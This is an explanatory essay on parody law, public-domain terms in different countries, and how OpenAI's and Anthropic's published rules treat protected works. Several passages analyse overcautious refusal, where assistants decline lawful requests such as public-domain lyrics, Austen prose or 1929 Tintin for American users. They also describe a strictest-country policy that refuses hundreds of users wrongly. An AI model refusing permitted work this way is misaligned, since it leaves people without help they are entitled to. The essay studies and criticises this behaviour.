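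The Eleventh Circuit lifted the ban. Birch (2001), in *SunTrust Bank v. Houghton Mifflin Company*, found that Randall had used Mitchell's material to attack Mitchell's romantic picture of slavery. In the original, a planter wins a slave in a card game, but in Randall's version the slave is cleverer than both players and arranges the result himself. The parties disagreed about whether the book was funny, but Birch thought this didn't matter. He treated any artistic work as a parody if it borrows from an earlier one to comment on it.

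Randall also kept details that had no obvious critical purpose, such as one character's fondness for lemon verbena, and Birch left open whether she had taken too much. The market evidence helped her more. SunTrust showed that its rights were valuable, since a publisher had paid "well into seven figures" to produce one sequel, but it offered little evidence that readers would buy Randall's book instead of a licensed one. SunTrust also required its licensed authors to avoid any reference to homosexuality, so it was very unlikely to license a novel in which Ashley Wilkes is gay.

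*Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* put the crew of *Star Trek* into the world of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, a Dr. Seuss book that many Americans give to new graduates. Its makers, called ComicMix in the case, copied 14 of the book's 24 pages and took pictures from other Seuss stories. The illustrator spent about seven hours making one drawing "nearly identical" to the original. The editor compared the two texts side by side in a chart to make the new one match the original's structure.

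McKeown (2020), in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. Comicmix LLC*, held for the Ninth Circuit that all four fair use factors went against ComicMix. ComicMix's book repeated Seuss's message that life is an adventure with setbacks and did not criticize him. Its creators had considered using other children's books, including *Pat the Bunny*, and admitted that another one would have served. They later claimed to be mocking the "banal narcissism" of the original, but McKeown dismissed this as an afterthought. They had also planned to publish in time for graduation season, and Seuss's company already licensed books based on the original, as well as joint projects such as a series with the makers of the Muppets.

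Randall needed Mitchell's novel to make her point, while ComicMix could have used almost any picture book. Randall also had a procedural advantage, because SunTrust wanted an order before trial and so had to show that it would probably win. ComicMix had to prove its own defence and offered little evidence about the market. The two courts therefore disagreed less than someone might think from the outcomes alone.

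### A joke used as a brand

A parody can be lawful under copyright law and still raise a trademark question if the joke is used as a product's name. For example, VIP Products sells a squeaky dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The label changes "Jack Daniel's" to "Bad Spaniels" and "Old No. 7" to "Old No. 2", and mentions the owner's carpet.

Under the *Rogers* test, courts had rejected trademark claims against artistic works at the outset unless the use of the trademark had no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misled people about the work's source or content. ComicMix won the trademark half of its case this way, and VIP wanted the same protection for its toy.

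The Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply the test. According to Justia's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the test does not apply when someone uses another company's trademark as a brand for their own goods. VIP had conceded that it used "Bad Spaniels" in this way. By contrast, the pop song "Barbie Girl" used the doll's name without suggesting who had made the record. A joke used as a brand has to pass the ordinary test of buyer confusion. The joke still counts against a finding of confusion, because people seldom think that a company is making fun of itself.

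VIP eventually won under the ordinary rules. In January 2025 a trial court found that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers (IPKat, *Ruff outcome as Bad Spaniels*, 2025), but held that it harmed the whiskey's reputation. This kind of harm is called tarnishment, and the owner of a famous trademark can sue for it even if nobody is confused. The Ninth Circuit reversed the tarnishment ruling on 4 August 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *Ninth Circuit Rules That a Parodic Dog Toy Does Not Dilute* (2026), the court held that an obvious parody makes tarnishment less likely, though parody is not a complete defence. The whiskey company had relied on an expert who cited general research on disgust and had never studied the toy. Tushnet (2026), in *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs*, notes that the expert accepted that no buyer would think the whiskey contained excrement.

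The victory came nine years after the first trial. A small seller who asks an assistant for a joke brand name may be within the law but unable to afford to defend the name in court.

### Style, expression and fan fiction

Many users ask for an imitation that doesn't mock anything, such as a poem "in the style of" a living writer. Copyright doesn't protect style or ideas, so these imitations often don't need to rely on fair use.

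It is hard to tell style from expression. In a famous passage that Birch quotes, Judge Learned Hand explained that anyone can describe a play in more and more general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, until the description is too general for copyright to protect. Hand did not say where that point lies, and Birch adds that no bright line exists. For example, a proud young woman who loses her comforts in a war is an idea, but Scarlett O'Hara, with her family, her suitors and the Union soldier she kills, is expression.

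A poem about tax returns with bouncing rhymes and invented animals uses only Seuss's style, but adding the Cat in his tall striped hat would take Seuss's expression. ComicMix took expression by reproducing exact compositions, down to the bends in a tree's branches. After Seuss's company sued, one of the book's makers offered to "replace the stuff that's too dead on". McKeown took this as evidence that they could have made the book without wholesale copying. She also warned against breaking a picture down into shapes and colours, because then nothing in it would be protected.

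An assistant can copy a protected work by accident. A model asked only for a style may produce a picture or verse close to one it learned from, just as a model asked for the 1928 Mickey may add features from later versions. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) reported experiments in which the large general-purpose models of that time generated non-transformative material.

Fan fiction is harder to classify because it uses protected characters on purpose, usually out of affection. A new story about Captain Kirk is an adaptation, and Sotomayor's remark about unauthorised sequels suggests that a new plot isn't enough to make it lawful. Souter's footnote helps the fan, since a free story with a few hundred readers is unlikely to replace a licensed novel. Birch likewise counted it against Randall that she sold her book instead of posting it online for free. None of these courts ruled on fan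 fiction, so a lawyer can say only that free stories with a new plot are safer than paid ones, and that stories that comment on the original are safer still.

### One song, four requests

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write new lyrics for a hit ballad from 2015 in which a man promises to stand outside his former girlfriend's window until she takes him back.

In the first version, the girlfriend answers that she moved out in March, the new tenants are frightened, and the police are on their way. The lyrics keep the title and opening line so that listeners recognise the song, and the rest is new. This is close to what 2 Live Crew did, and a lawyer could be fairly confident that the lyrics are fair use. A recording is a little riskier because it would probably use the whole tune, and Souter left open how much of the music a parodist may take.

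The second version uses the same tune to mock a senator who has put off a decision about a bridge for ten years. It uses the ballad only to comment on something else, as the Cat was used to comment on the Simpson trial. A lawyer would doubt that a commercial recording is fair use but would worry much less about one performance at a town meeting. If the written words are all new, the assistant has taken only a rhythm and perhaps a rhyme scheme, and the user copies the melody only by singing it. The user could also avoid the problem by choosing a tune in the public domain.

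In the third version, the user wants the song to be about a cat, so the girlfriend gets a cat's name, the window becomes a cat flap, and nine in ten lines stay the same. Kennedy had this kind of change in mind when he refused protection to people who "add a few silly words to someone else's song". A lawyer could be confident that publishing it without a licence would infringe. Nobody is likely to sue over one performance at home, but the assistant would still have reproduced most of a protected lyric.

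The fourth version puts the girlfriend's reply on T-shirts for sale. The words mock the ballad and a shirt carries no melody, so much of the copyright argument still applies. But the *Warhol* decision requires courts to assess each use separately, and the singer may already license shirts with the real lyrics. Souter said that a parody used to advertise a product deserves less indulgence than one sold for its own sake, and a slogan on a shirt is somewhere between the two. Trademark law also matters if the label uses the singer's name or logo as a brand. A lawyer would want to see the shirt first, but might think it more likely lawful than not if it had mostly new words and the seller's own name on the label.

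### What an assistant can observe

An assistant can usually tell what a joke is making fun of. The legal test is whether people could reasonably perceive a comment on the original, and most of the evidence for that is in the words or the picture. In the first song, the girlfriend's reply makes fun of the ballad, whatever the user calls the song. If the target is unclear, the assistant can ask what the joke is about.

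An assistant can see how much it takes from the original and, because it writes the draft, has some control over the amount. It can keep one recognisable line and make the rest new. This depends on how well the model has learned the original, since a model that has only partly memorised a lyric may reproduce a line without identifying it as a copy. The form is often clear from the request, and whether the user wants a verse, a logo or a product label helps the assistant tell which law applies.

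An assistant mostly can't see how a parody would affect the market for the original. It doesn't know whether the singer is about to license a comic version, and even the Supreme Court sent *Campbell* back to the lower courts because nobody had produced evidence about the market for rap versions. Courts also ask what would happen to the market if everybody did the same thing, which is a hypothetical question for one songwriter, but an assistant may get the same request from thousands of people.

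An assistant also cannot see what happens to its work later. A user might honestly say that a parody is for a school show, then sell the song a year later to a company for a car advertisement. That use would weaken the claim to fair use, even if the words stayed the same.

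## How does the answer change with the country and the date?

Tintin, the Belgian boy reporter, first appeared in 1929. Anyone in the United States may now draw him as he looked then, but in Belgium the same drawing needs a licence until 2054. An assistant that knows the character well can still give the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong country or year.

### Counting from publication and counting from death

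American law protects older works for 95 years from publication, while most other countries count from the author's death. Loughborough University's *From Fairy Tales to Franchises* (2026) roughly summarizes those terms as 70 years after death in Britain, Canada, most of the EU and South America, and 50 years in most of Africa and Asia.

Fifty years is the minimum under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The EU directive on copyright terms, which WIPO reproduces, explains that this period was for the benefit of the author and two generations of descendants, and that longer lives had made it too short. The directive therefore sets 70 years, counted from the 1 January after the death. If an author died in year D and a country counts T years, the work becomes free there on

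1 January of year D + T + 1.

Where copyright is counted from the author's death, all of an author's published books become free on the same day. Milne's two Pooh books became free two years apart in the United States, but in Britain both become free on 1 January 2027.

Under the directive, the copyright term for a work written by two people runs from the death of the survivor. For a film, it runs from the last death among the director, the screenwriter, the dialogue writer and the composer.

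The formula can give the wrong date if T is today's term and the copyright expired under an older one. Canada extended its term from 50 years to 70 at the end of 2022 but didn't revive expired copyrights. Milne's books have therefore been free there since 2007, although the formula with T = 70 gives 2027.

### The rule of the shorter term

A country normally applies its own copyright term to foreign works. Many countries make an exception called the rule of the shorter term, under which a foreign work's protection ends when either the local term or the term in its home country expires, whichever comes first.

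For works from outside the EU whose authors are not EU citizens, the EU directive requires member states to compare their own copyright term with the term in the work's country of origin and apply the shorter one. William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying* was published in America in 1930, and Faulkner died in 1962. The EU term, which lasts 70 years after the author's death, would protect the book through 2032. But its American copyright expired at the end of 2025, so the book is already free in the EU countries that apply the comparison to American books.

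Germany doesn't apply the rule of the shorter term to American works. A Frankfurt court held in 2003 that an 1892 treaty with the United States, which contains no such rule, is still in force. A German publisher therefore has to wait until 2033 to publish Faulkner without permission.

The United States doesn't generally shorten its copyright term to match the term in a work's home country. George Orwell died in 1950, so *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been out of copyright in Britain since 2021. In the United States, it is protected until the end of 2044 because it was published in 1949. An assistant therefore can't assume that copyright always ends sooner under American law.

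### Tintin, Pooh and Frankenstein's monster

Hergé, who created Tintin, died in 1983, so with a 70-year term his work becomes free on 1 January 2054. *Public Domain Day 2025*, by Jenkins and Boyle, gives the same year for the EU. The rule of the shorter term can't bring that date forward, because Hergé was Belgian. In the United States, the strips from 1929 became free on 1 January 2025 and those from 1930 a year later.

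An American artist may use only the early version of Tintin. Belga News Agency's *Beloved comic character Tintin enters US public domain with certain limitations* describes him as plumper, with a rounder head and without the later blond hair and brown trousers. ABC News' *Popeye and Tintin enter the public domain in 2025* calls that hair red and says the colours could lead to legal disputes, which a black-and-white drawing avoids. The early dialogue is in French, and a translation has its own copyright, so an American may translate the 1929 strip but may not copy a recent English edition.

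In Britain, Shepard's drawings of Pooh stay protected until 1 January 2047, twenty years longer than Milne's text, because the law treats the drawings and the text as separate works. If it treated them as one jointly authored work, the text would also stay protected until then.

From January 2027 a London publisher may reprint Milne's stories or commission new ones, as long as a different artist illustrates them from Milne's descriptions. A facsimile of the 1926 edition with its drawings will still need a licence. The Intellectual Property Office says that Disney holds British trade marks in the Winnie-the-Pooh name and in drawings of several characters, and expects them to continue after the books' copyright ends.

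In the United States, the answer to a request for a picture of Frankenstein's monster may change on 1 January 2027. Mary Shelley's 1818 novel has been free for generations, but most people picture the monster from Universal's 1931 film. According to Mental Floss' *12 Books, Movies, and Songs Entering the Public Domain in 2027* (2026), Universal registered the film on 16 November 1931 and renewed the copyright in 1959. The film therefore gets the full 95 years of protection and becomes free on that date, along with the monster's flat head and neck bolts. Until then, an assistant can draw Shelley's creature, who is eight feet tall with yellow skin and flowing black hair, though the user may not recognise him.

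The film's date is less certain in Europe. Its director, James Whale, died in 1957, so it can't become free in Germany before 2028. Whale was English, and Britain's version of the shorter-term rule doesn't normally apply to British authors, so a British user shouldn't rely on the American date.

### Parody and pastiche outside the United States

While a work is still in copyright, an exception may allow a joke or a tribute, and these exceptions also differ between countries. In January 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a politician from the Flemish party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at a New Year reception in Ghent. The calendar's cover imitated that of a 1961 comic book, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version showed the mayor of Ghent in the tunic, and people of colour and people in veils picking up the coins. The comic artist's heirs sued, arguing among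 other things that a parody must ridicule the work it copies.

In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery, but doesn't have to mock the work it borrows from. A songwriter who borrows a hit ballad to mock a senator has a doubtful case in America because the ballad isn't the target, but in the EU that alone doesn't defeat the defence.

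The European test can be stricter because it also requires a national court to strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the user's freedom of expression. The heirs said the calendar tied their comic to a discriminatory message. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if so, they had a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with that message, and left the decision to the Belgian court. An American court applying *Campbell* would not normally ask whether a parody's message was discriminatory.

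Pastiche, an imitation of another work's manner, had no European definition until 14 April 2026. The case was about two seconds of "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, which two composers had looped through the 1997 song "Nur mir". It was the dispute's second visit to the court, so lawyers call it *Pelham II*, after the record producer. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), pastiche covers a new work that

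- evokes existing works while being noticeably different from them;
- uses some of their protected, characteristic elements;
- uses those elements for a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with the works.

The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Someone who knows the original must be able to recognise the dialogue, but nobody has to prove what the artist intended. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), adds that hidden imitation and plagiarism don't qualify.

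Europe's pastiche exception allows much more affectionate borrowing than American law does. A book that put the *Star Trek* crew into Dr. Seuss's world lost in court in California because it didn't criticise Seuss. In Europe, its makers could argue that it was a tribute, though they would still have to justify how closely they copied his drawings. A pastiche may also be humorous, so it is hard to say what the separate parody exception still adds.

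The German Federal Court of Justice still has to apply the ruling to "Nur mir", which is why Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* says the ruling brought only "partial closure". EU law requires member countries to adopt the exceptions only for certain online uses, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. Germany's exception dates from June 2021 and applies offline too.

Section 30A of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* has allowed "fair dealing" for caricature, parody or pastiche since October 2014. Fair dealing is narrower than American fair use because the purpose must be on the statute's list. Contract terms that forbid what the section permits are unenforceable, so a picture library can't enforce a licence term banning such parodies. British courts still take guidance from *Deckmyn*, which was decided while Britain was in the EU, but the later *Pelham II* doesn't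 bind them.

Canada and Australia allow fair dealing for "parody or satire". Including satire avoids the American argument over whether the joke is aimed at the borrowed work, but the dealing still has to be fair. Japan has no parody exception. In 1980 its Supreme Court ruled against an artist who had put a giant tyre at the top of the ski tracks in another man's mountain photograph. Japanese law allows quotation, but the court didn't accept the montage as one.

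| Place | Rule | Borrowing a work to mock something else | Affectionate tribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, four factors | Sometimes lawful; harder to defend than parody | Hard to defend if sold |
| EU | Caricature, parody or pastiche | Can be parody, subject to a fair balance | Can be pastiche if the dialogue is recognisable |
| Britain | Fair dealing for the same purposes | Probably allowed if fair | Possibly pastiche; *Pelham II* not binding |
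| Canada | Fair dealing for parody or satire | Allowed if fair | A separate exception covers some non-commercial works |
| Australia | Fair dealing for parody or satire | Allowed if fair | No pastiche exception |
| Japan | No parody exception; quotation allowed | No specific exception | No specific exception |

### Four policies for an unknown country

An assistant often doesn't know where its user is, and even if it does, the user may publish somewhere else. As Jenkins and Boyle explain, courts generally apply the law of the place where someone uses the work, though the answer can depend on the circumstances. A comic on a public website may be used in a hundred countries at once.

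Suppose that in December 2026 a teacher asks an assistant to draw Tintin as he looked in 1929 for the cover of a school magazine. The teacher is in Ohio and will print the magazine there, so the drawing is lawful. But the teacher connects through a private network in Belgium and doesn't name a country in the request.

A company could tell its assistant to follow the strictest country's law. The assistant would then refuse American teachers until at least 2054, or until 2084 under the law of countries that protect works for as many as 100 years after the author's death. The policy would harm parody even more. Japan has the strictest law on parody, so every American and European user would lose an exception that their own law gives them. In return, the company would very rarely help with something unlawful.

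The law of the company's home country is simpler to apply. Under this policy, an American company's assistant would draw the cover for the teacher. It would also draw Tintin for a publisher in Brussels, who might then face a copyright claim from Hergé's heirs. The policy can also be too strict. A reader in Leeds who asked for a new chapter of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might be refused because of an American copyright, even though the novel is out of copyright in Britain.

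If the assistant follows the user's apparent country, it treats the teacher as Belgian and refuses. Internet addresses give the right country for most people, but not for travellers or people using private networks, and they don't show where the work will appear. Language is a worse guide, because French speakers in Montreal and Brussels live under different copyright laws. A business that knows which country its customers are in can do better by stating it in the system prompt.

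Finally, the assistant could make its answer depend on the country. It would explain that the 1929 Tintin is free in the United States but protected in the EU through 2053, and ask where the magazine will be published. If the teacher says Ohio, the assistant provides the drawing. This adds a step for everyone who asks, and some users will give whichever answer gets them the picture. It also works better for questions about the law than for requests for a drawing, because one answer can explain the rules in both places, but the assistant must either produce the drawing or not.

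As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 users request the 1929 Tintin, of whom 600 will publish only in the United States and 400 only in the EU, and no exception applies. Under the strictest-country policy, the assistant wrongly refuses 600 people. Under the American home-country policy, it wrongly helps 400. If it goes by each user's apparent country, and that is wrong for one user in twenty in each group, it wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly helps 20. Under the conditional policy, it makes no mistakes if everyone answers truthfully, but it has to question all 1,000.

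The conditional answer is worth the extra step when a work's status differs between the countries the user is likely to be in. Asking about the country would only be a nuisance for *Hamlet* or a film from last year, because each has the same status in all of them.

### Why stored legal knowledge goes out of date

Most of what a model is trained on about copyright was written before its training ended, and some of that text becomes wrong every 1 January. The first four Nancy Drew novels entered the public domain in the United States in 2026, as Jenkins and Boyle note. Universal's *Frankenstein* will do so in 2027. The Public Domain Review notes that in many other countries, the works of people who died in 1956 will also become free that year. A model whose training ended in mid-2026 has been trained on years of pages that treat the monster's neck bolts as Universal's property, so it may well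 answer in January 2027 that they are still protected in the United States.

A model becomes too strict as copyrights expire after its training ends. A change in the law can make it too permissive. Works from 1929 were due to become free in the United States in 1985, but Congress moved the date to 2005 and then to 2025. In 1996 a new law also restored American copyright in many foreign works that had been free there. Training data from before April 2026 doesn't include the meaning of pastiche in EU law.

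A company can help a model calculate copyright terms correctly by putting today's date in the system prompt. If the model has learned Hergé's year of death, it can then work out Tintin's European status in any year, but it can't if it has learned only the conclusion "Tintin is protected". A model may still repeat the old conclusion when the prompt includes the date, so developers should test whether it uses the date.

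It is hard to tell when a work becomes free if its publication date is uncertain. René Magritte painted *The Treachery of Images*, a picture of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe" in French, in 1929. It became free in the United States in 2025 only if it was also published, in the legal sense, in 1929. If it was first published through an exhibition in 1933, it becomes free in 2029. Jenkins and Boyle searched catalogues, magazines and biographies but couldn't establish the publication date. They also first assumed that Popeye's spinach was still protected, because it first gave him his strength in a comic strip from June 1931 and the term formula gives 2027. But they found no renewal for that strip in the renewal records and concluded that the spinach had probably been free for decades.

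Searching the web can supply a new ruling or a missing renewal record, but it can also turn up a statement that misleads because it is true only in some countries. Internet Archive's *In Praise of E. H. Shepard's Illustrations* (2025) describes Shepard's work as "now in the public domain" without naming a country in that sentence. This is true of his 1926 drawings in America, but it won't be true of them in Britain until 2047. Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, does name the country, labeling its edition of Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (2022) "Public domain in the USA."

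Searches also find owners' claims about their own rights. The owners of Charlie Chaplin's films have written to small theatres claiming that nobody may screen *The Gold Rush* (1925) without permission, because the screenplay is protected until the end of 2047. Jenkins and Boyle reply that the letters rely on the wrong section of the statute. The film entered the public domain in 1953 because its copyright wasn't renewed, and the screenplay followed in 2021. An assistant that searched for "Gold Rush copyright" and trusted the owners would repeat their mistake. It would do better to find the year of publication and the renewal record, then calculate when protection ends.

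## What rules do AI companies set, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, both publish instructions they give their models. OpenAI covers protected works in one sentence and two examples and leaves the rest to the model's judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic gave one of its models several detailed paragraphs on the subject, including a fixed date, a ban on drawing known characters and instructions for handling users who keep asking.

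### OpenAI's rule on creators

OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, published on 27 October, ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the highest level, called "root", apply in every conversation, and neither users nor developers who build services on the model can switch them off. Instructions in OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from developers and users. Guidelines come last, and the model may set them aside when the context calls for it.

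OpenAI's root-level rule on creators requires the assistant to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while still trying to help the user. The rule goes back at least to the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among that version's top-level rules. In one of OpenAI's two examples, a user asks for a song's lyrics, and the assistant declines to give them in full but offers a summary. In the other, a user asks for the text of a paywalled newspaper article, and the assistant declines but offers to work from excerpts.

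A rule about respecting rights works only if the model knows which rights exist. Milne's 1926 stories are no longer under copyright in the United States, so an assistant that knows this can reprint a page of them there without breaking the rule. An assistant that has mainly learned from the lyrics example may refuse to reproduce the lyrics of any song, however old.

Another root rule covers text that users supply. If a user pastes in restricted or sensitive material and asks for a translation or summary, the assistant should normally help, because the user already has the material. OpenAI says the model often lacks the context to judge whether the user has the right to provide it, so the assistant should assume that the user does. The company may still block requests or act on complaints by other means.

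It is unclear how far the exception helps someone who pastes in a hit song and asks for a Spanish version. It lifts only the limits on restricted and sensitive content, so the rule on creators still applies. A translation is an adaptation, and a user who has the right to paste a lyric into a chat may not have the right to adapt it. If the assistant assumes the user has permission, it will translate the song. The exception doesn't apply if the user gives only the title, because it covers only material in the user's message.

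OpenAI also restricts what an assistant may ask. Under its rule on illicit behaviour, the assistant must refuse when a user reveals an unlawful purpose, but it must never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI's example is about the volume of a bomb. If the same rule applies to copyright, an assistant shouldn't ask whether a birthday card is for sale and then refuse because the answer is yes. Asking which version of Pooh the user wants is easier to defend, since OpenAI encourages clarifying questions about the user's goal. A question about the country of publication falls somewhere in between.

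Local law can also change the answer. When it forces the assistant to leave something out, the assistant has to say so. For example, a teacher who appears to be connecting from Belgium and is refused a drawing of the 1929 Tintin would at least learn that the refusal had to do with the country.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes to the guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and a new section about the model's abilities and limits. They list nothing about creators, local law or text supplied by users, so the October rules on these subjects are probably still in force. Those rules may have had small edits, because the notes also mention "a few other small changes" without describing them.

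### Claude's rule on lyrics and books

Anthropic's most detailed rule is in a system prompt of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, then its most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) prohibits Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. The ban covers a chorus, a last line, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song.

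Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, and Anthropic gives a Shakespeare sonnet and a Keats ode as examples. That cutoff matched United States law in 2024, when works from 1928 entered the public domain. By the time Anthropic published the prompt, works from 1929 and 1930 had too, so the exception was two years behind the law. It will be three years behind on 1 January 2027.

The date allows some works that are still protected in other countries. Milne published *When We Were Very Young*, a book of children's poems, in 1924. The exception lets Claude recite a poem from it to a reader in London in December 2026, although the poems stay protected in Britain until the end of that month.

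The exception also leaves out prose. The paragraph that bars Claude from reproducing passages from books exempts only old lyrics and poems. Read literally, it stops Claude from quoting the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Anthropic almost certainly didn't intend this, and a later sentence about pictures exempts public-domain works in general. But a model that follows the wording closely might still refuse to quote the novel.

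Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not on what the user says, and must decline if it is unsure. After declining, it must keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. These instructions are meant to stop users from wearing an assistant down or extracting a song line by line. They also make Claude's honest mistakes hard to correct. If Claude wrongly dates a 1925 poem to 1935, even a user with the first edition can't change its answer.

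OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat users' claims of ownership in opposite ways. OpenAI's assistant assumes that people have the rights to what they paste in, while Claude doesn't accept "this is my own song" as a reason to continue. A songwriter who pastes in unreleased verses for advice will probably have little trouble, because Claude won't recognise them as anyone else's, but someone whose song is already on the radio may have more.

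### Claude's rule on drawings

The same prompt covers pictures, including those Claude draws by writing code. Claude must not copy a particular artwork, book cover, poster or logo, and it must not draw a known character "at all". Anthropic explains that a character has protection of its own, so a new pose, colour or scene doesn't make the picture original. Judge Ikuta reasoned similarly in the Batmobile case.

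Claude has to consider the finished picture as a whole, so a blue hedgehog who runs very fast counts as Sonic even if the user doesn't name him. After declining, Claude may offer a different picture, but it can't include any of the original's signature features or real names. Claude also mustn't describe what it left out or explain how to make a drawing more like the real character.

Anthropic's ban on drawing known characters appears to exempt those in the public domain, though Anthropic could have been clearer. The rule first states the ban without exceptions, but a list of permitted subjects near the end includes "public-domain works", with a warning that a studio's modern redesign of such a work is not in the public domain. The warning would make little sense if the exemption didn't cover characters, because characters are the main thing that studios redesign. If the ban overrode the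 exemption, Claude couldn't draw public-domain characters as well known as Hamlet or Dracula.

Writing about characters is much less restricted. Anthropic says Claude is willing to write creative content about fictional characters, without distinguishing between free and protected ones. A user can therefore get a new story about Captain Kirk but not a sketch of him. American law treats both as adaptations of *Star Trek*. Claude's rule is stricter than the law for some drawings and looser for some stories.

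### Where the rules apply

The September wording doesn't apply to every Claude model. The 9 November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also offers, has no paragraph on lyrics or drawings (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A picture of Mickey Mouse seldom creates such a risk. By November Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each with its own prompt. Two people using the same app can therefore get different answers if they select different models.

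A published prompt is only part of what the model receives. The Opus 5 prompt mentions an "ip_reminder", one of several notes that Anthropic may add to a conversation when the user's message triggers an automatic check. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the prompt for an older model, Opus 4.7, already mentioned it in April 2026. Neither prompt includes the reminder's wording. Opus 5 may therefore refuse to give lyrics because of its training or the reminder, even though its published prompt has no rule about them.

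The prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says they don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build services on Claude. A greeting-card firm that uses the API gets the trained model without the September rule and has to write its own.

Other published rules are less specific. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI forbids users to violate other people's intellectual property rights, but a ban on users doing so doesn't settle what the model should do with a request for Pooh. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it said the model would refuse to imitate the style of a living artist, which goes further than copyright law does.

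### Four requests under both sets of rules

Suppose a user in Ohio makes four requests in December 2026: a drawing of Mickey Mouse as he looked in 1928, a portrait of Sherlock Holmes, the lyrics of a song from 1930 and a parody verse.

Mickey's 1928 design is out of copyright, so under OpenAI's rule the assistant should draw him. But trademarks are intellectual property too, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the assistant should treat them, so the user's plans for the drawing could matter. Claude Fable 5.1 is subject to both a ban on known characters and an exemption for public-domain works. The exemption is more specific, so it should prevail as long as Claude leaves out Disney's later changes. But Claude is also not allowed to draw logos or brand figures, and a cautious model could refuse because of Disney's *Steamboat Willie* trademark.

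Sherlock Holmes is an easier case. The last of Doyle's stories entered the public domain in the United States in 2023, and they are all in the public domain in Britain because Doyle died in 1930. Both companies' rules allow a portrait based on the stories, but Claude would have to avoid copying a recent screen version, in line with the warning about modern redesigns.

George and Ira Gershwin wrote "I Got Rhythm" in 1930, and it became free in the United States on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's rule allows the assistant to provide the words, but its example of refusing song lyrics includes no date, so a model might refuse this song too. Claude has to refuse because the song does not date from before 1929, even if the user correctly explains American copyright terms. The refusal would be right for a user in Britain. Ira Gershwin died in 1983, so his lyrics stay protected there until the end of 2053.

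In the parody verse, a former girlfriend answers the man outside her window. The verse keeps the opening line of a 2015 ballad and mocks the rest. Neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's mentions parody. OpenAI's assistant could write the verse on the grounds that fair use doesn't violate anyone's rights, or it could leave out the borrowed line to be cautious. Claude can't reproduce even part of a song's lyrics, so it would have to leave out the opening line and write the reply in new words. Claude's version might still be funny, but fewer listeners would recognise the song.

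| Request | US law, December 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude Fable 5.1's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of the 1928 Mickey | Free; trademark limits on merchandise | Allowed if the model knows the law | Probably allowed; two clauses conflict |
| Portrait of Sherlock Holmes | Free | Allowed | Allowed, except modern redesigns |
| Words of "I Got Rhythm", 1930 | Free | Allowed by the rule; the example suggests refusal | Refused |
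| Parody verse with a borrowed opening line | Probably fair use | Left open | New words allowed; borrowed line refused |

Claude also may not draw the cartoon of Disney's Pooh as an exhausted salesman, because its rule forbids drawing a known protected character for any purpose.

### Lawsuits over song lyrics

OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the aims of its Model Spec. Anthropic gives no such reason in its prompt, but it faces more lawsuits over lyrics than OpenAI does.

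In October 2023 the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They alleged that Claude gave out lyrics on request, and sometimes even when nobody had asked for an existing song. For example, they said Claude used lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked to write a new song about the death of Buddy Holly.

The two sides settled part of that dispute in January 2025, when the judge approved an agreement about Claude's outputs. Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. Two months later the judge declined to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case went on. The same publishers filed another suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs.

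Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell then filed their own suit. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a public archive of Claude's prompts, compared the new prompt with the previous one, for Fable 5. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noted that the paragraph on lyrics appeared within days of news of the suit, and he doubted this was a coincidence.

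The timing of the new suit suggests it may be why Anthropic tightened its rule on lyrics or moved it into the published part of the prompt, but Anthropic probably had such a rule already. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked, unofficial copy of the previous model's fuller prompt, which required Claude to keep quotations under 15 words and never reproduce lyrics, poems or full paragraphs. A leaked copy is weak evidence, but this one agrees with what Anthropic had already promised in court. Willison also found that Anthropic omits parts of its prompts from the published version.

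The suit also can't explain the ban on drawing characters, because music publishers don't own characters such as Sonic. Willison suggests that Anthropic hadn't worried about pictures before because it has no separate image generator, and that Fable may now draw well enough in code for pictures to be a concern.

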